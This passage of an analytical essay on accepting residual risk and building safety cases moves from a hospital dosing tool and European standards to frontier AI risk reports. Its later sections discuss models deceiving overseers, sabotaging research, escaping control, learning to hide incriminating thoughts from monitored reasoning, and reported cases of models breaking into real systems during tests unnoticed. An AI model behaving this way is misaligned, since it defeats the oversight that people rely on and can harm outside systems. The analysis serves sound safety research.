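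CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft technical standard from two European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. ISO 14971 does the same for medical devices. The draft makes the provider responsible for evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. A note in it also equates the state of the art with what people generally accept as good practice, which is close to what Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared.

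Leaving the level open is reasonable, because one standard has to cover exam marking, border control and medical triage, and no single level would suit them all. But two companies with the same product and evidence could both follow the standard faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

The standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft in early December 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German consultation period as 11 September to 11 November. Under a temporary measure, CEN and CENELEC (2025) skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation result is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but a well-founded objection to the rules on acceptability might not affect the first edition.

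A provider can presume that following a published standard satisfies the law only once the standard is harmonised, meaning that the Commission has formally cited it. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a companion standard on quality management passed its vote in June 2026, but lists it as not yet harmonised.

### Why the overall risk needs its own judgement

Suppose a hazard has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of killing someone, and the limit for any one hazard is 1 in 10,000. As a single entry it exceeds the limit tenfold. An analyst then splits it by cause into 20 equal entries, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. Every entry now passes, and the log shows twenty acceptable risks. Together they still come to

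20 × 1/20,000 = 1/1,000.

MOD calls this "accident splitting" and warns against it. It can happen without dishonesty. Separate entries for each cause help engineers choose safeguards, but it is a mistake to apply the limit to each entry. An analyst can avoid this by adding up the risk from all the entries that lead to the same harm and comparing the total with the limit. The result is then the same however finely the log divides the causes.

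Even if nobody splits any hazards, 150 separate hazards can each pass and still add up to too much risk. A maker that wants the total to stay below 1 in 10,000 would have to keep each of 150 equal risks below 1 in 1.5 million. It makes more sense to allow more of the total risk for the hazards that are hardest to reduce.

A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose the average patient's chance of serious harm from the dosing tool is 1 in 10,000, but 60% of the risk falls on the 5% of patients whose kidneys are failing. Their chance is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 times the average, or about 1 in 830, which the hospital might refuse even if it would accept 1 in 10,000.

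Some harms can't be added together. The draft European standard covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no agreed way to weigh a serious bleed against an unlawful rejection for a job. The draft has separate procedures for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for overall residual risk. Where the harms differ in kind, the overall judgement has to be argued in words, and whoever makes it should record which harm they gave the most weight and why.

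### Acceptance rules for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. They can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

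For each of the main systemic risks, a developer that signs the Code defines measurable tiers, based mostly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it decides that they are.

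The Code is stricter than Article 9 in that it calls for an explicit safety margin. Like the draft standard, though, it lets the company set the level of acceptable risk.

Developers' own policies rely mostly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. Reaching a level triggers stronger safeguards. Such thresholds give useful early warning because a developer can test for a capability before any harm occurs. But they can't serve as acceptance criteria for residual risk, because they leave out how well the safeguards work. For example, a model below a threshold, with no special safeguards, might carry a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000. A model above it might carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, but if its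 safeguards remove 99% of that, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than the first model's.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains its thresholds, between 29 April and 8 July 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic described updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A company that learns more about a danger should improve its definitions, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so outsiders can see each change. But fixing criteria in advance gives less protection when one company writes the rule, applies it and amends it. Whenever a threshold changes, the company could publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording to show whether the change affected the outcome.

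Anthropic soon applied the research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then on 10 November that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

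Acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger could arrive before safeguards are ready. Under the Code, developers should likewise act if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. However, outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test result. Meeting the threshold also does not establish how much risk follows from faster research, or how much of that risk Anthropic would accept.

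The August report doesn't give a number for that either. In it, Anthropic argued that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 2% and 60% gets a 0.8% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail. A reader who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% gets 0.02%, forty times lower. Without a stated limit, neither reader can tell whether the risk is acceptable.

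### Who has the authority to accept a risk

A patient who takes a blood thinner bears the risk of bleeding and also gets the protection against clots. With frontier AI, the risk can fall on people who get none of the benefit, because a pandemic or a cyberattack would also hurt people who had never used the model.

Suppose a company expects to earn £50 million from releasing a model, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does £100 billion of harm to everyone else. The expected harm is £100 million. If the company is worth £10 billion, it can't lose more than that in a disaster, so its own expected loss is only £10 million. Release is worth £40 million to the company, and it could reach that conclusion from a correct risk analysis. Society gains only if the model's users benefit by more than £50 million, the difference between the expected harm and the company's earnings.

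Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the European Commission's view, from 2000, that judging what risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility". They doubt that standards bodies can take on this responsibility. These bodies are typically made up of technology industry insiders, have little experience of human rights and give outsiders few chances to take part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want a regulator with political legitimacy to guide the judgement, and they want affected groups to have a say in it. The European Parliament's amendment on external stakeholders, which was not adopted, would have helped a little with this.

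The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier models. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

Developers know their models best and can act quickly, while a government may favour growth over safety or set a limit that is out of date within a year. These are good reasons to have developers supply the estimates and to review any limit often, but leaving the decision with developers would also require a company to have the right to accept a risk on behalf of people who have no say in what it does, and these reasons do not give it that right. MOD refers larger risks to more senior managers, but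 this does not help when the people at risk are outside the company.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so AI is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He proposes principles for AI legislation, and he thinks it matters whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. His point about the odds is a reason not to rely on benefit–risk tests alone, because AI's benefits could far outweigh its risks even if developers left out cheap safeguards that would have made the risks much smaller.

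A public limit on risk would achieve little by itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt a release. American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If the government set a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would rely on those firms to report whether they met it.

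Authority to accept a risk can also end up with the wrong party further down the supply chain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations deploying their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. On that principle, the hospital using the dosing tool can answer for how its pharmacists check orders, but it should not have to accept a risk from the model's training data that only the supplier can examine or reduce.

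## Setting out the argument that the risk has been reduced

With a second check on orders for patients with failing kidneys, the hospital expects its dosing tool to cause one serious bleed in 21 years, which meets its limit of one in 20 years. The overdose entry in the log can now be marked as a pass. But the log has 55 entries, and passing them all is not enough to justify using the tool. The hospital also needs a safety case, which explains why the entries, taken together, show that the tool is acceptably safe.

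### From hazard log to safety case

The most direct kind of safety case goes hazard by hazard. For the dosing tool, it would say that the tool is acceptably safe for advising on one blood thinner in adult inpatients because:

1. the residual risk of each listed hazard meets its criterion;
2. the list of hazards is adequate;
3. the safeguards do not undermine one another;
4. the overall residual risk is acceptable.

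The log has a row for each hazard, and these rows supply most of the evidence for claim 1. It has no row for the list as a whole, how the safeguards interact or the total risk, so authors can easily leave out the other three claims.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the log omits the standing order that becomes too strong when a patient's kidneys fail, every entry can pass and the patient can still bleed. If prescribers read less carefully because they trust the hard limit, they can miss twice as many of the smaller overdoses even though the limit passes its test. The combined risk can also be unacceptable when each of the 55 risks is acceptable on its own.

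Suppose the hospital is 99% sure of claim 1 and 80% sure of each of the other three, and these doubts are independent. It should be 0.99 × 0.8³ = 51% sure that the whole argument holds. More testing of the listed hazards could raise its confidence in claim 1 to 99.9%, but its confidence in the whole argument would still be 51%. Raising its confidence in any one of the other claims from 80% to 90% would increase that figure to 57%.

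A tool may still be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though the risk could have been very low anyway.

Even specialists can leave a gap at claim 2. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, sketch an illustrative safety case whose top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support this goal by arguing that the developer has controlled two hazardous events: the model gives access to weapons capabilities, or it only pretends to share its developer's aims. Controlling both events would establish the goal only if nothing else could cause a catastrophe,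 which needs a separate claim.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries later adopted it. Many engineers draw the safety case's argument as a diagram. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram runs from a goal at the top to references to test results and other data at the bottom. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

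*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme with three parts. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Philosophers call this rule a *warrant*, and authors often leave it out because they find it obvious.

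Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for arguing that a model does not help hackers places evidence directly under the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. A reader would need to know why a model that fails a particular set of tests poses no risk at all. Writing that rule down makes its weakness plain, because hackers may have better tools than the testers had.

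The claim should also identify its "particular object" by version. Many AI products run on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change it without notice. A claim about "the dosing tool" could become false after such a change.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would make a step of the argument fail. It can be about the claim ("two patients bled last year"), the evidence ("somebody miscounted the test orders") or the warrant ("real overdoses are harder to spot than test ones"). "AI is unpredictable" is not a defeater, because it is not about a particular step.

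### One branch of the argument

The table sets out the argument for the overdose hazard. The details are invented, as before.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Overdoses from version 3 of the tool cause at most one serious bleed in twenty years, at 100,000 recommendations a year |
| Evidence | Without safeguards, ten overdoses a year would reach patients. The hard limit blocked 400 of 500 test overdoses, and pharmacists caught 45 of the other 100. |
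| Warrant | The safeguards stop the same share of real overdoses as of test overdoses, the second check works as well as the first, and one overdose in 20 causes a serious bleed |
| Defeater, answered | Some doses reach patients before a pharmacist has checked the order |
| Defeater, still open | A test with 100 orders is too small to establish the pharmacists' catch rate |

To answer the doubt about unchecked doses, the hospital searches a year of records and confirms that nurses gave 400 of the 100,000 doses before any pharmacist had seen the order, mostly at night. If those orders miss the second check as well, the expected rate of bleeds rises by less than 1%. Even if overdoses were ten times as common among them, the rate would be one bleed in 20.5 years, just inside the limit, so this step of the argument still holds.

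The doubt about the sample is more serious. A result of 45 in 100 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 55%. The tool meets its limit only if the true rate is at least 42%, and at 35% it would cause one serious bleed in 17 years. If pharmacists went on catching 45%, the hospital would need about 700 test orders to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 42%. It can collect these by planting 14 test orders a week for a year, but not before release. It could therefore write beside the claim:

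"The 45% catch rate comes from 100 test orders. We think there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is below 42%, in which case the tool exceeds its limit. We will plant 14 test orders a week until December 2027 and will extend the second check to more patients if the rate proves too low."

Whoever approves the tool then accepts a one-in-four chance that it will exceed its limit. This may be reasonable, since the excess is likely to be small and the hospital will find out within a year, but the approver might have refused on the same evidence if exceeding the limit could have caused a death.

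In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. This slightly lowered its confidence in the report's conclusion, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a doubt that was tolerable for Opus 4 has to be reexamined for its successors.

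### Four forms of argument

The overdose branch compares an estimated rate with a limit. Other branches may need a different kind of warrant.

| Form | Reasoning | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A measured value is on the safe side of a limit | The measure tracks the harm, the limit is in the right place, and the gap exceeds the error |
| Comparative | The system is no riskier than one already in use | The comparison is like for like, and the older risk was acceptable |
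| Conformity | The maker followed a recognised guideline | The guideline suits this kind of system, and following it lowers the risk |
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm even if somebody tried to make it | The tests drew out everything it can do, and neither it nor the tools around it have improved since |

In a threshold argument, the limit is usually harder to defend than the measurement. Mowshowitz describes a test that Anthropic uses to judge whether its models could replace its researchers. The test measures the share of past technical problems at the company that a model can trace to their root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a stronger internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Both scores are clearly below the limit, but a critic will ask why the limit is 85% and not 65%.

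A threshold argument can also fail while the risk stays low, as METR thinks may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic set that threshold as an early warning, so crossing it does not mean the danger is already present. A developer that had argued directly about the harm would not need a new argument once the threshold was crossed, unlike one that had relied on being below it.

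Comparative arguments are popular for AI because absolute risks are so hard to estimate. But Lee and colleagues note that the older system, human or automated, often never had a formal safety assessment itself. Another problem arises when companies compare their systems with one another's. If five developers each sell a model that would help the same attacker, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the danger, because the attacker could use one of the other four. All five arguments are sound, but the attacker still gets all the help he needs. It is therefore useful that Anthropic's August report gives both the total risk and the risk that its own models add.

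Conformity is the easiest form of argument to check, and it works well where long experience has shown that a guideline prevents accidents. There is little such experience with frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier developers cannot yet derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, as other industries can. Even for medical devices, following ISO 14971 mainly shows that the manufacturer used a sound process, because the standard lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

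An inability argument is the strongest of the four while it remains true, because it doesn't depend on safeguards. A model that cannot design a weapon poses no risk of that kind, whoever obtains it. But a new version, further training or better tools around the same model can make the argument false without any visible sign. The developer then has to argue from its safeguards, and should prepare that argument in advance.

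### Anthropic's August 2026 assessment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most elaborate published arguments about a frontier system. It covers the situation as of 15 July 2026 and focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company intends to keep Model 2 internal.

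Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as *misaligned* if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company trains into its models. Honest mistakes do not count. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe, which include sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code to help future models, and escaping from the company's control.

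The argument consists of eight claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour found so far was not catastrophic and mostly served the task at hand |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, the training process, and alignment tests |
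| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic holds with less confidence |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A model would probably need several attempts, and the company would notice at least one |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Partly Claim 1 |
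| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | A careful search for routes to catastrophe |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting a flaw unnoticed is hard, and few people would have a motive |

Claims 2 to 6 cover misalignment that arises by accident and does harm by one of the eight routes. Anthropic divides this risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

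risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nothing prevents.

The three factors can differ greatly. Known misalignment certainly occurs, so the argument that its risk is low depends on Claim 2 (the harm is small) and Claim 5 (the company would probably stop it). For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, because Anthropic is much less confident that it could prevent the harm.

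### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 supports the other claims without itself stating that any of these risks is low. It is needed because most of the evidence for the others is that Anthropic looked for something and did not find it. Anthropic infers that severely misaligned earlier models would have shown it in tests, and that a model's reasoning or actions would reveal an attempt to sabotage research. Both inferences fail if a model can plan and act without leaving traces. Anthropic made the same point in its April 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying it did not think the model's capacity for deception would "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". In August it made this point its first claim and acknowledged that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

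A shared foundation makes two claims more likely to fail together. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, Claims 4 and 5 each have a 2% chance of being wrong, and if it is false, each has a 60% chance. Each is then wrong with a probability of

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 4.9%.

Someone who treated them as independent would put the chance that both are wrong at 0.049² = 0.24%. The correct figure is

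0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.6² = 1.8%,

nearly eight times higher. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, most of the danger comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. More evidence for Claim 1 would therefore reduce the risk estimate more than the same effort spent on Claim 4 or 5 alone.

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 on similar grounds. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, the company has already been badly wrong about its tests, so it is less likely than usual to stop the harm. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, which partly allows for his objection. The formula is valid as long as the last factor is estimated for the case where the misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed.

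### The claims about the list and the safeguards

Claim 7 serves as the claim that the list of hazards is adequate, and Mowshowitz rejects it too. He finds the eight routes plausible, but does not accept that ruling them out rules out everything else. A company that has thought about eight dangers will naturally have answers to them. It would need to be tested on dangers it had not prepared for to show that it could also handle a surprise. He also objects that the assessment concentrates on intentional harm. In the failures at OpenAI that led up to the attack on Hugging Face, much of the damage was incidental, including corruption of the training process.

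Anthropic deserves credit for stating Claim 7, since it gives critics something definite to attack. But its eight claims do not address whether the safeguards undermine one another, and Mowshowitz describes one way they might. Anthropic relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning. If the results influence training, models may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, and a safeguard would then weaken the evidence for Claim 1. This danger needs its own place in the argument, because assessing each safeguard separately would miss it.

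### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in its 2025 pilot report, and kept almost the same wording in February 2026. In its April assessment, the company rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. It said it chose the higher rating out of caution, given greater uncertainty.

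This can sound like a contradiction, but it is a reasonable way to treat an argument that might be wrong. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it has a serious flaw. A company that is 99% sure of the argument should put the risk at

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 50,000.

If the company's confidence in the argument falls to 90%, the same calculation gives a risk of about 1 in 9,200. The company's estimate should then be more than five times higher than before, even though the argument still concludes that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and none of the argument's claims have changed.

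The incidents were a good reason for lower confidence. Models had broken into real systems during tests, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed until a review prompted by events at another company. Attacks on outside companies during tests were not among the eight routes, and the delay in noticing them counts against the assumption in Claim 5 that the company would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts from UK AISI's exercise when it published the report on 14 August, and it published its study of them on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, is harsher about the models' behaviour than the July disclosure. This suggests that the company was right to raise the rating without waiting for a flaw in a particular claim.

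Mowshowitz thinks the higher rating was unavoidable for a simpler reason. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and the overall risk includes that risk, so it cannot be "very low". Anthropic could reply that "low" in Claim 8 was only an upper limit. But Anthropic has not defined the boundary between the two ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the argument is inconsistent or just loosely worded. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", but admits that any rating without strict definitions is partly a matter of impression.

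### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that frontier developers and their allies use the name without following the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case for it. The literature on frontier AI mostly argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing bad enough to prevent release. The safety case then comes too late to change the training data, the training method or the decision to build the model. The result may be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company had already made. Flashman made a similar complaint about the NHS standards.

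Proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI cite their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In those industries, work on the safety case begins with the system's design and continues until the system is retired. If AI developers leave out the early or late stages of that work, they can no longer appeal to the record.

AI developers have less to work with at the design stage than aircraft makers, who build to a specification. Lee and colleagues stress that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on testing, but developers should still justify the choices they do make in advance. One such choice was to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in stopping at legitimate obstacles. If a safety case begun before training had listed those exercises as a safeguard, the developers would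 have had to say which claim would replace them.

Defenders can also say the practice is changing. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one proposal they criticise could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training, and that later work briefly discusses development. Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff use it widely. For Model 2, it began with limited use in places with better controls. The review was short, and most of its evidence came from earlier versions, but it took place while the company could still change how it used the model.

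Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen because someone whose job is to show that a model is safe will look for support and may stop once there is enough to fill the document. Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism applies to safety cases written at the end of development. They see a proper safety case as a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

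That reply is only partly convincing, because an author can also favour one conclusion from the first day of a project. Defeaters are a better protection, provided that someone other than the author is responsible for raising them and that the unanswered ones stay in the document. Lee and colleagues defend the format differently, as a discipline for reasoning under uncertainty, because it forces people to state their claims and the baseline they are comparing with. Evidence is also hard to dispute when it comes without a stated conclusion.

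Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now says he was wrong, because they reveal a great deal that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Yet the arguments in the August report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better ones and assumed these were the best the company could find. A report that can make a reader less confident in its conclusion is more than a rubber stamp. But Greenblatt's worry is also about the people who write such reports, and a sceptical reader's reaction is not evidence about them.

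## How these arguments fail and how reviewers find the faults

Safety arguments often contain faulty reasoning, and careful readers disagree about where it is. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported a small study in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the researchers separately read three published industrial safety cases, marked every step they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list. They counted 29 fallacies in a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 2 in a case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and 14 in a preliminary case for managing Europe's airspace as a single system.

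In the first case, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18, but only four were the same. All four were of one type, reasons that do not bear on the claim, and nearly every example of that type repeated a single step in the argument. Leaving that type aside, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found three, with none in common. Each reviewer thought the wording was misleading in two places, but they chose different places. The calculation that estimated the missing risks at the warfarin service can't give a figure when reviewers have no findings in common, because it divides by the number they share.

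The counts don't measure how bad safety cases are in general, because the reviewers chose these three for being easy to follow without specialist knowledge, and the two airspace cases were still preliminary. The reviewers judged only the reasoning, so all three systems may be safe. But the disagreement is a good reason to have at least two people read a safety case separately, and to give little weight to a single reader who finds nothing wrong.

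### Fallacies that hide residual risk

Greenwell and colleagues then combined their findings with five existing lists of fallacies to make a list of 33 fallacies in safety arguments. The eight groups in the list are circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence and misleading language. The table gives the six fallacies that probably matter most for residual risk, with invented AI examples.

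| Fallacy | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant premise | "The monitor is effective, because engineers have specified it and staff know how to use it." | Plant some faults and report how many the monitor catches |
| Arguing from ignorance | "We know of no other way the model could leak patient records." | Say who searched, how, and what that search would have found |
| Fallacious composition | "The note-taking tool and the dosing tool are each safe, so the ward can safely use both." | Analyse what passes between them |
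| Omission of key evidence | "The model refused every dangerous request in English, French and Spanish." (In Polish, it helped.) | Report every test, including the failures |
| Oversimplification | "The model cannot attack a network, because it failed our test." (The test gave it no tools, but customers do.) | Test it with the tools, or limit the claim to use without them |
| Circular argument | "The model's account of its own reasoning is honest, because the model told us so." | Find evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty |

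An irrelevant premise is easy to miss because it is usually true. The aircraft spacing case gives four reasons for believing that a training programme for flight crews was well designed. Three of them are that somebody had specified some part of the programme, but a bad programme can also be fully specified. A hazard log has the same fault when it uses evidence that a safeguard is present to support a claim that the safeguard works.

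In the airspace case, both reviewers objected to fallacious composition. The authors argued that each region was safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. The two hospital tools could fail in the same way. Suppose the note-taking tool records a patient's weight of 150 pounds as "150", and the dosing tool reads it as kilograms. The patient weighs 68 kilograms, so a dose proportional to weight would be 2.2 times the correct amount, even though each tool did what its maker had tested.

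Arguing from ignorance is a fallacy only if nobody has looked hard enough for evidence. One of the two reviewers marked a step in the clay case as this fallacy, but both later agreed that the reasoning was sound. The case did omit some key evidence. Experts chose which scenarios to study, but the case did not list the ones they had considered and rejected, so a critic could not tell whether the panel had dismissed a serious danger or never thought of it.

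Authors are very unlikely to write that a system is safe because they want it to be, so Greenwell and colleagues deliberately left "wishful thinking" off their list. An assumption can still do a lot of damage when nobody writes it down.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed. Fuel probably overflowed through a valve during in-flight refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed, so an analyst who asked only how each part could break might have missed the danger.

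The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official findings that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The table compares some of the safety case's statements with the facts.

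| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some pipes had none |
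| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If the leak rate was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. Anyone who maintained Nimrods could have corrected this figure, and anyone who flew them could have corrected the entry about the pipe. But crews at the aircraft's base did not know that the safety case existed, and the full version was available only on one computer terminal at a site belonging to the contractor, BAE Systems.

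The contractor's reports also left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The manual does not give the overlap between these two groups, so adding the percentages could be wrong. Even if they overlap completely, 40% of the hazards had no final decision, so nobody could properly conclude that the overall risk was acceptable.

Haddon-Cave traced these faults to an assumption, shared by all the organisations, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe that will treat the safety case as paperwork, so they see an open hazard as an unfinished form and don't check that the fire suppression system is there. There had even been a warning during those 30 years, when crews found that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling and that the fuel could run along the outside of the aircraft and get back in.

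A reviewer who checks an argument step by step will not find an assumption like this, because it is not one of the steps. But it may lead to mistakes that mostly point the same way. All four errors in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was. They are not a fair sample, because they were selected for the manual as errors connected with a fatal fire, but a reviewer can collect a fair sample by checking random pages. If ten factual errors found this way all make the system look safer, carelessness alone is a poor explanation, because errors equally likely to point either way would all point towards safety only about once in 1,000 times.

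In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the work and apologised. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", a recommendation he repeated in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The new name would give authors a different question to start from, though it would not have repaired the aircraft's insulation.

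### Looking for evidence that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, shares Greenblatt's worry that the author of a safety case will look mainly for evidence in its favour. She argues that engineers should counter this bias by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

The bias can be large even if the author is honest. Suppose an unsafe system would pass any given safety test half the time. If the author names three tests in advance, the system has a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. If the author instead runs six tests and can find a reason to set aside the failures, the chance of having at least three passes to report is 42 in 64, or about 66%. An honest author can find such reasons because most tests have some defect, and people search harder for defects in results they dislike.

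Defenders of safety cases reply that someone is supposed to challenge each one. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who has described seven "traps" for authors, thinks an objective challenge will show whether a safety case is strong or weak. He also thinks organisations train people to write safety cases but often forget to train people to criticise them. In one of his traps, an author claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence, so the diagram looks complete even if the log is full of open entries. Such a diagram would have looked complete for the Nimrod, despite the open entries in its log.

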